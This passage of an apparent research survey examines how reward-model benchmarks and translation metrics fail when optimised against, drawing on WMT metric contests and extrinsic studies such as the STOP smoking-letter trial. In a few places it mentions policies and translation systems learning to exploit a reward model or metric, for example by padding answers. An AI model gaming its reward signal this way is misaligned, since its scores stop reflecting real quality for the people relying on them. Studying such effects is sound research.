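For example, suppose the true score again follows the curve d − 0.2d² and the proxy's score is d. Up to the true score's peak at d = 2.5, the area between the curves is 1.04 and the area under the true one is 2.08, so γ is 0.5. If optimisation continues to d = 5, γ rises to 2. A perfect proxy would have a γ of 0.

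Reward models with a lower γ gave better results in both best-of-64 and PPO. But measuring γ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 runs of that model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that could predict γ with fewer runs. They tried 16 benchmark designs. The table shows six, with the share of the variation in γ that each explained for one of the two policies.

| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | Variation in γ explained |
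|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o solution | 21% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% |

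The first row covers the design of the maths problems in the original RewardBench, where human solutions averaged 219 tokens, because people skip steps, and machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that correct and wrong responses differ as little as possible except in correctness. They also recommend comparing several responses per prompt, taken from many different models. Restyling one wrong solution three times was a poor substitute for using different models, because all three versions contained the same mistake.

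RewardBench 2 follows much of this advice, using sets of four responses from a pool of 20 models. Kim and colleagues also tried their design on code and safety with nine reward models. The design did better than the existing benchmarks in both, but for safety, only the ranking of the reward models agreed reasonably well with the results.

Kim and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to their own method, recommending γ as a check on a benchmark and not as the goal of benchmark design. The benchmark designs that best predicted γ weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. With 14 reward models, a difference of that size could be chance, but the reasoning behind the caution is still sound because γ describes best-of-N, and PPO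 results also depend on the algorithm and its settings.

### One metric to choose and to grade

The same problem now occurs in machine translation, where many systems generate several translations and use a metric to pick one. If researchers then grade the system with that metric, its score will rise whether or not the translations are better. Pombal and colleagues call this metric interference.

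The study examined a translation model that writes 20 candidates for each sentence, scores each by its similarity to the others, and keeps the highest-scoring one. COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics, while chrF measures overlap as BLEU does, but of characters rather than words. The results below are for English to Chinese, where the effect was strongest.

| Metric that chose the translation | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
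|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Using COMET to choose translations raised the COMET score by more than a point, but every other metric in the table fell. Between two ordinary systems, a COMET gap that large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time.

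Given BLEU's record, its fall isn't good evidence that the translations became worse, and earlier studies with human judges had found that this kind of selection improves translations. But COMET can no longer measure how much they improved. In the 2024 WMT contest, a system that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

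Researchers often respond by evaluating with a different metric, but Pombal and colleagues found this inadequate. COMET and BLEURT were trained on similar data, and using BLEURT to choose translations also distorted COMET's scores for individual sentences. Language models used as judges had the same problem. When the judge Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

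Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Models trained on the selected examples scored higher on that metric, but they also outscored a model trained on random examples on most other metrics. The improvement was probably real, though its size was again uncertain.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method learns how COMET relates to several other metrics on translations that weren't selected using COMET, then uses those metrics to estimate the score COMET would have given the affected system without interference. Among the strongest systems, the corrected scores reached 0.685 on a measure of agreement with human rankings, against 0.678 for uncorrected COMET. Across all systems, the two were practically equal. The correction relies on metrics that may share COMET's errors, so it can remove only part of the distortion.

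*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) was more cautious, choosing translations with one fixed metric and grading them with five others, including BLEU. One of the five, XCOMET, belongs to the same family as the metric used to choose the translations, so it wasn't a fully independent check. People also evaluated the English-to-Japanese translations.

### Validating a score that will become a target

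A metric that is valid for measuring ordinary outputs can be invalid as a training target. Suppose a chatbot's longer answers are usually better because they contain more information. A metric that counted words would agree well with human ratings of those answers. If a developer then trained the chatbot to raise its word count, it would learn to pad its answers, and the same metric would no longer agree with the ratings.

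High agreement on ordinary outputs is therefore evidence only that a score can measure text that wasn't optimised for it. To validate the score as a target, researchers need outputs that a system produced while optimising it. They could take the top-scoring responses from samples of 4, 64 and 1,000, or responses from several points in a reinforcement learning run, and have people judge whether quality still rises with the score. Using a second reward model as the judge would be cheaper, but it might share the first one's errors.

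A fixed benchmark can't replace this test, as the collapsed policy in the R-Align experiment illustrates. Even a successful test only supports using the score with a similar policy and method, up to the amount of optimisation tested. Few such tests exist, partly because each needs new human ratings. Pombal and colleagues could compare COMET with human judgment under interference because the WMT organisers had already paid for ratings of the affected system. Pombal and colleagues report a shortage of such data for studying other cases, including training on preferences.

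## What can reward-model benchmarks take from machine translation's metric contests?

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a contest for translation metrics every year alongside its contest for translation systems. People judge new translations each year, so the organisers can find out whether last year's best metric still works on this year's systems. RewardBench 2, by contrast, is a fixed set of prompts, responses and labels that anyone can download.

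### How the contest works

The organisers choose new source texts, and research teams and companies translate them. Metric developers receive the sources and the translations, usually with a reference, and return a score for every translation. People judge the same translations, and the organisers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with those judgments.

The developers can't tune their metrics to the answers. According to the WMT (2026) schedule, they got the test set on 23 July and had to submit by 2 August. For the contest's error-marking task, the public leaderboard compared entries only with the output of a simple baseline, and WMT (2026) warned that these scores didn't reflect the true outcome. Builders of reward-model benchmarks could copy this by keeping their labels private and replacing the prompts every year, though they would have to pay for new labels each time.

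### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. The texts were chosen to be hard to translate. The table shows average agreement with human judgments over the 14 pairs that had references. "Segment level" is the contest's name for item level, and most segments in 2025 were about a paragraph long.

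| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model asked for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3 model, given a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Language model asked for a score | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Counts shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
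| COMET-22 | Learned from human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Learned from human ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Language models were the best at ranking whole systems but poor at comparing translations of the same text. Simple reference-based metrics did best at this segment-level comparison, which surprised the organisers because learned metrics had outperformed simple ones in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suspect the result was due to harder and longer texts, fewer texts per language and a wider range of languages, but they couldn't establish the cause.

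Some teams had trained their translation systems to score higher on learned metrics, which partly explains the system-level results. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. The simple metrics also depend heavily on good references. Their system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower in the languages with the weakest references than in those with the strongest.

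The organisers presented the 2026 results in Budapest in October. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists their report as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which is also its main finding. This is good news for developers of reward models, who need scorers that take little compute.

### Marking errors instead of giving an overall rating

WMT has changed how it collects human judgments several times. *FiRE* (2026) recounts that from 2008 to 2016, annotators ranked five translations of each sentence from best to worst. The contest then moved to ratings out of 100, many of them from crowdworkers. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to mark the errors in translations from the 2020 contest. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowdworkers and clearly preferred the human translations. Some learned metrics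 agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowdworkers did.

*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) notes that expert error marking then became the standard for judging metrics. In this scheme, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights each error, names its type and grades its severity. A minor error generally takes 1 point off the score and a major one takes off 5. For most languages in 2025, WMT used a cheaper version called error span annotation (ESA), in which annotators highlight errors without naming their type and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

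The weights given to major and minor errors are a convention. When WMT converted marked errors into scores in 2026, it deducted 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one. Under these weights, five minor errors are worse than one major error, while under the older weights they were equally bad.

More careful annotation can also separate systems that looked equal. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT's ESA scores divided eight systems into four groups, while qualified annotators with enough time distinguished all eight. This is evidence of greater precision, but precise annotators can still share a bias.

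The bad responses in RewardBench 2 have known faults, but the benchmark counts a wrong date and a dangerous falsehood the same. It could grade errors by severity in mathematics, factual answers and precise instructions, where annotators can usually agree on what an error is. This would be much harder for advice or fiction. Hiring experts to judge long texts is also notoriously difficult, as Gehrmann points out.

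### Counting ties

Two translations without errors get the same MQM score, so error marking produces many ties. Earlier measures of agreement handled these poorly. In 2023 Deutsch and colleagues proposed treating a tie as a judgment that a metric can get right or wrong:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both tie) / all pairs.

A metric that calculates scores to many decimal places almost never produces an exact tie. Tie calibration therefore treats any difference up to a certain threshold as a tie, and chooses the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

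Suppose four translations of one sentence get these scores:

| Translation | Human error score | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.88 | 90 |
| B | 0 | 0.86 | 90 |
| C | −1 | 0.79 | 90 |
| D | −6 | 0.55 | 60 |

Metric P orders five of the six pairs correctly but puts A above B, which the annotator tied. With a threshold of 0.02, P ties A and B and gets all six right. With a threshold of 0.07, it also ties B and C and drops to five. Metric Q gets four right because it ties C with both A and B, and no threshold can separate translations with the same score. If the organisers ignored human ties, P would get five out of five and Q three out of five, and Q would get no credit for correctly tying A and B.

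Tie calibration helps metrics with finely graded scores more than language models that output round numbers. This may be one reason the language models did badly at the segment level in 2025.

A human tie can also mean that the scale was too coarse. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, point out that a metric loses credit if it correctly separates two texts that both got a 4. Averaging several people's marks doesn't solve this. Three people had rated each summary in the study from 1 to 5, which allows 13 averages. When people compared pairs of summaries, they confirmed the order 88% of the time if the scores were one whole mark apart, such as 1 and 2, but only 42% of the time if the difference came from averaging, such as 1 and 1.33.

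Most reward-model benchmarks declare a winner for every pair, so they have no ties. RewardBench 2 has a small Ties domain, and other benchmarks could add pairs of answers that judges consider equally good. These pairs would help detect reward models that give equally good answers very different scores, which pushes the policy towards one answer for no reason. But the builders would need several judgments per pair to distinguish equally good answers from answers that readers disagree about.

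### Allowing for uncertainty

WMT used to score metrics at the system level by the share of system pairs that they put in the same order as people did. This gives a metric no credit for reversing two systems that are practically equal, and full credit for a lucky guess. In 2024 Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how certain the two orderings are. For each pair of systems, A and B, a significance test gives one p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's. A value near 0 is strong evidence that A is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that B is better, and 0.5 favours neither. The credit for the pair is

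1 − |human p − metric p|,

and the metric's result is the average over all pairs.

| Human p | Metric p | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.05 |

Lavie and colleagues calculated both versions for 2025. The metrics scored nearly the same on both, but the soft version sorted them into 20 statistically distinct groups instead of 10. The soft version has a technical flaw, because it averages segment scores to get a system score, and BLEU and chrF don't work that way.

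A benchmark in which reward models pick the best of four responses does not compare systems, so it has no direct use for this measure. Researchers could still use the measure to check the benchmark against trained policies. For each pair of reward models, they would compare the p-value for the difference in benchmark scores with the p-value for the difference between the policies trained with them. A pair would score only about 0.5 if its benchmark scores clearly differed but its policies did not, as happened among the nine well-matched reward models that Malik and colleagues tested.

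Reward-model leaderboards could immediately adopt another WMT practice, which is to give metrics the same rank unless a significance test finds a difference between them. The procedure can still give different ranks to two indistinguishable metrics. Under this rule, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Claude Opus 4, which score 76.7 and 76.5 on RewardBench 2, would almost certainly share a rank.

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter to people, though. In the 2025 data, a gain of 0.87 BLEU had an 80% chance of being significant on BLEU scores alone, but a gain of 3.0 BLEU was needed for an 80% chance of a significant difference in human scores. A similar conversion between benchmark points and policy quality would help developers, but researchers would have to train far more policies to produce one.

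### Metrics that can't know the answer

In 2024 Perrella and colleagues introduced sentinel metrics, which lack information needed to judge a translation properly. One is given only the source text and predicts how good a translation of it will be. Another is given only the translation. If a sentinel metric does well, the test used to evaluate metrics is flawed.

An easy sentence might have two translations that deserve scores of 95 and 90, and a hard sentence two that deserve 50 and 45. A source-only sentinel, which scores without using the translations, might give 90 to both translations of the easy sentence and 50 to both of the hard one. If the organisers compare all four translations with one another, the sentinel gets four of the six pairs right. If they compare only translations of the same sentence, it gets neither of the two pairs right. WMT now groups comparisons by source sentence,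 on the advice of Perrella and colleagues.

Lavie and colleagues report that the sentinels ranked low in 2025, as they should. This is true of the source-only sentinel, which scored 0.193 at the segment level. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so its result is the share of pairs that the annotators tied. But the translation-only sentinel scored 0.494, higher than CometKiwi-22 and all 12 of the general language models that the organisers tested. Either fluency alone reveals a lot about quality, or the test disadvantages language models. Either way, a segment-level score of 0.49 is weak evidence that a metric compares the translation with its source.

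Reward-model benchmarks already compare responses to the same prompt, so they avoid the grouping problem. They could easily add sentinels of their own, such as a scorer that counts words, one that prefers any refusal, or a reward model trained on responses without their prompts. Picking the best of four responses at random succeeds 25% of the time, so a sentinel that scored well above that would show that the benchmark rewards a shortcut. The word counter would measure how well a scorer can do on the first RewardBench using length alone, and the refusal scorer would measure how well one can do on RewardBench 2's Safety domain just by favoring refusals.

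### Tests built to break metrics

A challenge set concentrates on a particular kind of error, of which ordinary test texts may contain few examples. For the ACES set, people or scripts inserted errors of known types into correct translations, and a metric passes if it scores the damaged version lower than the correct one. The challenge sets in the 2025 contest revealed that some metrics accepted fluent but irrelevant text, showed gender bias or did poorly on languages with little training data.

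WMT organises this as a game between "Breakers" and "Builders". The Breakers write the difficult examples, and the organisers mix them into the test data. The Builders then score everything, and the Breakers get the scores back to analyse.

The 2025 contest also produced an accidental challenge set. Some systems translated into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in the wrong script. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify translations that the first annotator had marked below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of bad translations caught with the share of flagged translations that were bad. For Serbian, a second annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and chrF only 17%. For Arabic, the second annotator reached 98% and Claude 4 reached 77%, just one point above the source-only sentinel. So many of the Arabic translations were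 bad that a metric could get the sentinel's 76% by flagging all of them.

The organisers had used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would judge, and these systems had passed that filter without a warning. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every system in 2026.

Reward-model benchmarks already contain challenge sets, though not under that name. The LLMBar pairs in RewardBench and the off-topic answers in RewardBench 2's Focus domain both target a known weakness. But the benchmarks don't regularly receive new attacks from people who didn't build them. Nothing about reward models prevents outsiders from contributing such attacks, which could include responses from policies that had learned to exploit an earlier reward model.

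### Is choosing the best of four a system-level test?

Gehrmann argues that RewardBench 2 neglects the segment level, because accuracy at picking the best of several outputs "more closely matches a system-level assessment". He suggests this could help explain why benchmark scores predict policy quality poorly.

Classifying RewardBench 2 as a system-level test looks wrong. A system-level test averages each system's scores before comparing them, whereas RewardBench 2 compares responses within each prompt and then averages the results. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar contest for spoken language, counts the ability to pick the best translation of a single source as segment-level performance.

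Averaging a reward model's scores before comparing two systems can reverse the result of comparing them prompt by prompt. Suppose system A's answers are better than system B's on all four prompts. A reward model gives A's answers 10, 4, 4 and 4, and gives each of B's a 5. A's average is 5.5, so the reward model ranks the two systems correctly. Yet it scores the better answer higher on only one of the four prompts, so it would be a bad choice for best-of-N.

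Gehrmann's complaint about calibration is sound, since best-of-four accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. But best-of-four accuracy is already a segment-level test, so more segment-level testing wouldn't necessarily fix the weak link between benchmark results and policy quality.

Choosing among good candidates is also hard for translation metrics. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three learned metrics on the 2025 data and found that they agreed with human preferences between two translations only 56% to 58% of the time. The contest offers better methods for measuring this weakness, but its metrics still have it.

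### Two fields that rarely cite each other

To find out how much researchers in evaluation and reward modeling learn from each other, Gehrmann examined the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, about 10,000 citations per field and year. He assigned cited papers to a field by looking for words in their titles or abstracts, such as "metric" for evaluation or "reward" and "policy" for reward models. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between fields. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models.

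Keywords are a crude guide, since the abstract of the original BLEU paper mentions "human judges" but doesn't contain the word "metric". The separation also has exceptions, such as ReMedy, a 2025 translation metric that Tan and Monz trained with reward-modelling methods. Even so, the gap is large enough that better keywords probably wouldn't close it.

M-RewardBench includes pairs of translations that people had rated. It concluded from the harder pairs that reward models needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but it hadn't tested a translation metric. Gehrmann then ran one on those pairs, the 550-million-parameter CometKiwi from 2022.

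| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86 | 80 | 79 |
| English to German | 68 | 61 | 69 |
| Chinese to English | 59 | 77 | 76 |
| German to English | 59 | 71 | 62 |

The small metric won clearly in only one direction and lost badly in another. It averaged 68 across all four, while the language models each averaged about 72. The scores are whole numbers, so each direction probably had about 100 pairs, and if so, the metric's six-point lead in English to Chinese could be chance. The result still supports Gehrmann's main point that the creators should have included a translation metric, since a far smaller model from 2022 was competitive at judging translations out of English.

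His second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgments of summaries. The task was to decide whether an article supports its summary. A metric trained on SEAHORSE's own data correlated with the human labels at 0.59, while the language models he prompted scored 0.42 to 0.50. The trained metric had the advantage of learning from the same kind of labels, including any quirks in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for the human raters, so the two models' errors probably have common causes. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither shows that specialised metrics would beat current ones.

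### One task and a yearly budget

Translation is unusually well suited to metric contests because the source text determines what a translation should convey, and professional translators can identify departures from it. A reward model may have to score proofs, poems and medical advice, and no single group of experts could mark the errors in all three.

In July 2026, WMT dropped English to Korean from its metric contest because it couldn't obtain human evaluations. A year earlier, it had saved money by having people judge only the half of the texts whose translations differed most between systems. Builders of reward-model benchmarks could likewise pay experts only for prompts on which reward models disagree, though this would miss errors that all the models share. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes ranking metrics by how much human judging they save.

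Frequent repairs also make results harder to compare from year to year. The 2026 contest introduced contrastive ESA, in which annotators judge several translations of a text together. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe entering that contest without knowing how the new method would shift the human scores. They chose settings that worked almost as well when the cut-off between good and bad translations moved, rather than those that scored highest on older data. Developers who filter training data by reward-model score could take the same precaution.

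A small version of WMT's metric contest seems feasible for reward models, with a few subjects, new prompts each year, private labels and expert judges. WMT tests how well metric scores match human judgments of finished translations, but it doesn't train a translation system on each metric. A contest for reward models would also need to train policies on at least a few of the entrants and have people judge those policies.

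## Do readers do better with the texts they rate highly?

WMT's contest uses people's judgments of translations as the standard for metrics. But readers can like a text and still get little use from it. Only an extrinsic evaluation would show this, and researchers have run few such evaluations.

### Letters to 2,553 smokers

STOP was a program that wrote personal letters to smokers to help them quit. Each smoker filled in a four-page questionnaire about their habits, reasons for smoking and earlier attempts to stop, and STOP turned the answers into a letter of four small pages. Its letter to one woman who smoked to cope with stress explained that most ex-smokers feel calmer than they did when they smoked.

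*Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, 2001) describes how the team tested STOP. They wrote to 7,427 people whose doctors had them on record as smokers, and randomly divided the 2,553 who agreed to take part into three groups. One group received letters that STOP had written for them. Another received a fixed letter, made by running STOP on a blank questionnaire and tidying up the result. The third received only a note of thanks.

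Six months later, 154 people said they had quit. The team asked them for saliva samples and confirmed 89 as non-smokers. Another 33 of the 154 had started smoking again before a nurse could collect a sample, according to the medical report of the trial, *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001).

| | Tailored letter | Fixed letter | No letter |
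|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 857 | 846 | 850 |
| Confirmed as having quit | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 95% interval | 2.3% to 4.7% | 3.0% to 5.8% | 1.5% to 3.7% |
| Remembered the letter | 67% | 44% | – |
| Kept the letter | 30% | 19% | – |
| Commented on the letter | 20% | 12% | – |

The tailored letters got more attention. One smoker reported having "carried mine with me all the time", though another found the letter patronising. But people who received a tailored letter quit at a slightly lower rate than those who received the fixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

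The two groups didn't differ significantly in how useful or relevant they found their letters, and their quit rates showed no clear difference either. STOP is therefore not an example of readers rating a text highly but failing to benefit from it. The signs of engagement were misleading, because a developer who had counted how many people remembered or kept their letters would have chosen the tailored version, which costs more to produce and worked no better.

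Memory was also a poor measure. Lennox and colleagues found that about a fifth of the people who had received no letter said they remembered getting one. Their percentages differ slightly from those above.

### Why the trial was so large and explained so little

The £75,000 that the trial cost over its 20 months came to roughly £30 per smoker, most of it for staff time. It had to be large because few smokers quit in any six months, and each person gives only a yes or a no. If the true quit rates in two groups are p and q, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level needs about

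n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

people in each group. Lennox and colleagues expected 8% of smokers to quit without a letter and wanted to be able to detect a rise to 13%, which takes about 590 people per group. The actual rates were much lower and closer together. If the true rates were 3.5% and 4.4%, the trial would have needed more than 7,000 people per group to tell the two letters apart.

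It could still rule out a large benefit from tailoring. The 95% interval for the difference between the letters runs from 2.7 percentage points in favour of the fixed letter to 1.0 in favour of the tailored one. Reiter and colleagues point out that even a gain of one or two points is medically useful if it is cheap, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains just possible.

The trial couldn't show why tailoring had failed to help. Reiter and colleagues discuss four explanations:

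- **The wording may hardly matter.** A brief talk with a doctor raises quit rates by about two points, and the fixed letter had already achieved nearly that much. Perhaps all that counts is hearing from the doctor.
- **The program may have known too little.** One mother's earlier attempt to quit had failed because of the stress of a child's tantrum, which a multiple-choice questionnaire would never reveal.
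- **The letters may have left out what smokers needed.** STOP followed a psychological theory about when a smoker is ready for practical tips, and only about a third of its letters included any. Every fixed letter did.
- **The letters may have helped only some people.** There were weak signs of a benefit for heavy smokers and for those who had lost hope of quitting, but too few of them quit to settle the matter.

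The lack of practical tips is the best-supported explanation, since it was the most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters. A small, cheap study of readers' comments might have exposed this problem before the trial began.

Other trials were more favourable to tailoring. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a review of 25 trials with 28,189 participants, in which people who received tailored materials were 1.31 times as likely to quit as those in the comparison groups. STOP's tailored letters did about as well when compared with no letter (a ratio of 1.35). The review's evidence was weaker when tailored materials were compared with standard ones. In *Effectiveness of personalised risk information and taster sessions*, a tailored letter combined with an introductory session more than doubled the odds that smokers would attend a stop-smoking service, compared with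 a generic letter, and more of them quit. But because the session came with the letter, the result doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed.

### Preferring graphs but deciding better with text

Staff in neonatal intensive care monitor babies using on-screen graphs of measurements such as heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether written summaries would help them more. Forty doctors and nurses looked at medical scenarios, each covering about 40 minutes, and chose suitable actions from a list of 18. Half the scenarios were shown as graphs and half as text written by two human experts. The participants chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and were just as fast, but most said they preferred the graphs.

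Here the staff did better with the text but preferred the graphs, possibly because they used similar graphs every day. Part of the text's advantage may have come from the experts' choice of what to mention rather than from the use of words.

The BabyTalk project then built software to write such summaries automatically. van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, tested it with 35 staff and 24 scenarios taken from the records of real patients. Each person saw eight scenarios as graphs, eight as human-written text and eight as computer-written text. The score for a scenario was

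share of the appropriate actions chosen − share of the inappropriate actions chosen.

Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35. Participants averaged 0.33 with graphs, 0.34 with the computer's text and 0.39 with the human text. They scored significantly higher with the human text than with either alternative, but their scores with the graphs and the computer's text didn't differ significantly. Some called the computer's text "awkward" or "inconsistent", although participants on average did about as well with it as with the graphs they were used to. Portet and colleagues, who helped to build the software, described the project in 2009.

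van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that the computer's text was at least as good as the graphs. That goes a little too far, since a study of this size could miss a modest difference in either direction. They had already recruited every junior and senior doctor on the unit, so they couldn't simply add more people. The human text may also have had an unfair advantage. The three clinicians who wrote it also decided which actions counted as appropriate, and they may have emphasised the readings that they thought called for those actions.

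### Metrics that agreed only with each other

Both neonatal studies compared only two or three formats, which is too few to show whether a quality score predicts how well people do. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) reports results for 15 systems. Each system produced short descriptions meant to pick out one piece of furniture or one person from a group.

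In their second experiment, Belz and Gatt had people read a description, then look at the pictures and click on the one they thought it described. Belz and Gatt recorded reading time, the time taken to find the picture, and errors. They also calculated eight scores, including BLEU and ROUGE, for how closely each system's descriptions resembled human ones.

| System | BLEU | Time to find the picture | Errors |
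|---|---|---|---|
| IS-FBN | 0.52 (highest) | 2.19 seconds | 6.0% |
| T-AS | 0.34 | 1.77 seconds (fastest) | 4.7% |
| IS-FBS | 0.17 (lowest) | 2.18 seconds | 7.3% |

People took longest to find the picture when given text from the systems with the highest and lowest BLEU scores. Across all the systems, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.04 with the time to find the picture and −0.08 with errors. Only one of the 24 correlations between a resemblance score and a measure of performance was statistically significant, and it linked better scores on NIST, a variant of BLEU, to slower reading. With 24 tests, one such result could easily be chance.

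The resemblance scores mostly agreed closely with each other, though. BLEU, for instance, correlated at 0.89 with a measure of whether the system and the human writer had mentioned the same attributes. This agreement would have reassured someone checking one metric against the other, but neither metric predicted how well people did.

Belz and Gatt call their result unambiguous, but it rests on only 15 systems, so the 95% interval around BLEU's correlation of 0.04 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The task may also have been too easy to reveal important differences, because every system's descriptions fitted only the intended object. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that human-like wording helps readers, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

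It didn't test ratings by people either. In *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) discuss a study in which human evaluators couldn't distinguish the output of the best neural systems from that of a simple rule-based program, or from expressions written by people. They suggest that this could be because the evaluation relied only on ratings. If ratings can't distinguish two systems, they can't predict which one readers will do better with.

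### Good answers, confused users

Language models add a difficulty that the smoking letters didn't have, because users help determine what the model writes. In his overview for the *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations*, Reiter describes a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues of how well models respond to health questions. The models did well when the researchers gave them a complete medical scenario or when another language model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described the situation in a confused way.

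The failure of the simulated patient matters most for evaluation, since simulated users are an obvious way to make realistic tests less expensive. A language model playing a patient probably states the relevant symptoms more clearly than a worried person would. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, but a developer would need to test them with real users to find out. Even this study used invented scenarios, and Reiter would ideally test models on patients asking about their own health.

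Software that does its task well may also make little difference to the work around it. In the same proceedings, Braun (2026) reports on a company that manages energy contracts and received up to 1,200 customer emails a day. Its new email program could label each message by topic and urgency, find the customer's records and suggest a reply template. Braun gives an accuracy of 0.90 for topics and 0.85 for urgency, but those figures appear to average separate yes-or-no decisions for each category. In his more detailed results, the program gave 75% of the test emails the right topic and 79% the right level of urgency.

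Staff spent eight weeks getting used to the program, and Braun then measured three periods of ten days.

| Period | Emails opened per day | Average handling time |
|---|---|---|
| Language features off | 486 | 3 min 19 s |
| Language features on | 546 | 2 min 39 s |
| Language features off again | 677 | 2 min 25 s |

Staff took 20% less time in the second period, when the features were on, but became faster still when Braun switched them off again. Handling times tended to fall as the workload rose, so the apparent saving may have come from busier days. Customers with urgent problems got a first reply sooner, after 260 minutes instead of 293, but the wait for low-priority emails rose from 300 minutes to 491.

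In a survey, 59% of the staff still wanted to keep the new program with the features, 11% wanted it without them, and 30% wanted the old software back. On average, they were almost exactly neutral about whether one version made them more productive, which fits the measured times. So their preference wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the features may have made the work more pleasant without making it faster. Braun also didn't measure the quality of the replies or customer satisfaction.

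More than half of the emails belonged to none of the five topics the software recognised, and staff wrote 54% of their replies without a template. Both facts limited the possible savings, because even a perfect classifier would not have helped with many emails. Braun notes that the team could have seen the problem with topics before building anything.

Programmers in another trial did misjudge the effect of their tools. Reiter's *More on evaluating impact* describes a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, half of them with AI assistance. The developers thought the tools helped, but tasks took 19% longer with them. Coding assistants have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the result is still a reason not to ask users to estimate how much time a tool saves them.

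### About one paper in a thousand

These studies show that approval and performance can differ, but there are too few of them to estimate how often they do. Reiter (2026), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, measured how rare such evidence is. He defines impact as a change in an outcome that matters to an organisation or its users, measured once a system is in real use. The neonatal experiments don't meet this definition because they took place away from the ward.

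He searched the titles and abstracts of 105,850 papers in the main archive of language-processing research and found 41 with numerical results on impact. He added four he already knew of that didn't contain his search terms, for a total of 45, or 0.04% of the archive. Allowing for others the search missed, his best estimate is 0.1%, and he expects the true figure to lie between 0.05% and 0.2%.

Of the 45 papers, 37 reported A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a system to randomly chosen users. Only one, the STOP study, reported a clinical trial. Just 14 gave their impact study at least half a page and a table or figure. In one paper, an experiment on live deliveries reduced delivery defects by 8.79%, but the paper covered it in a few sentences and gave much more space to its metric scores.

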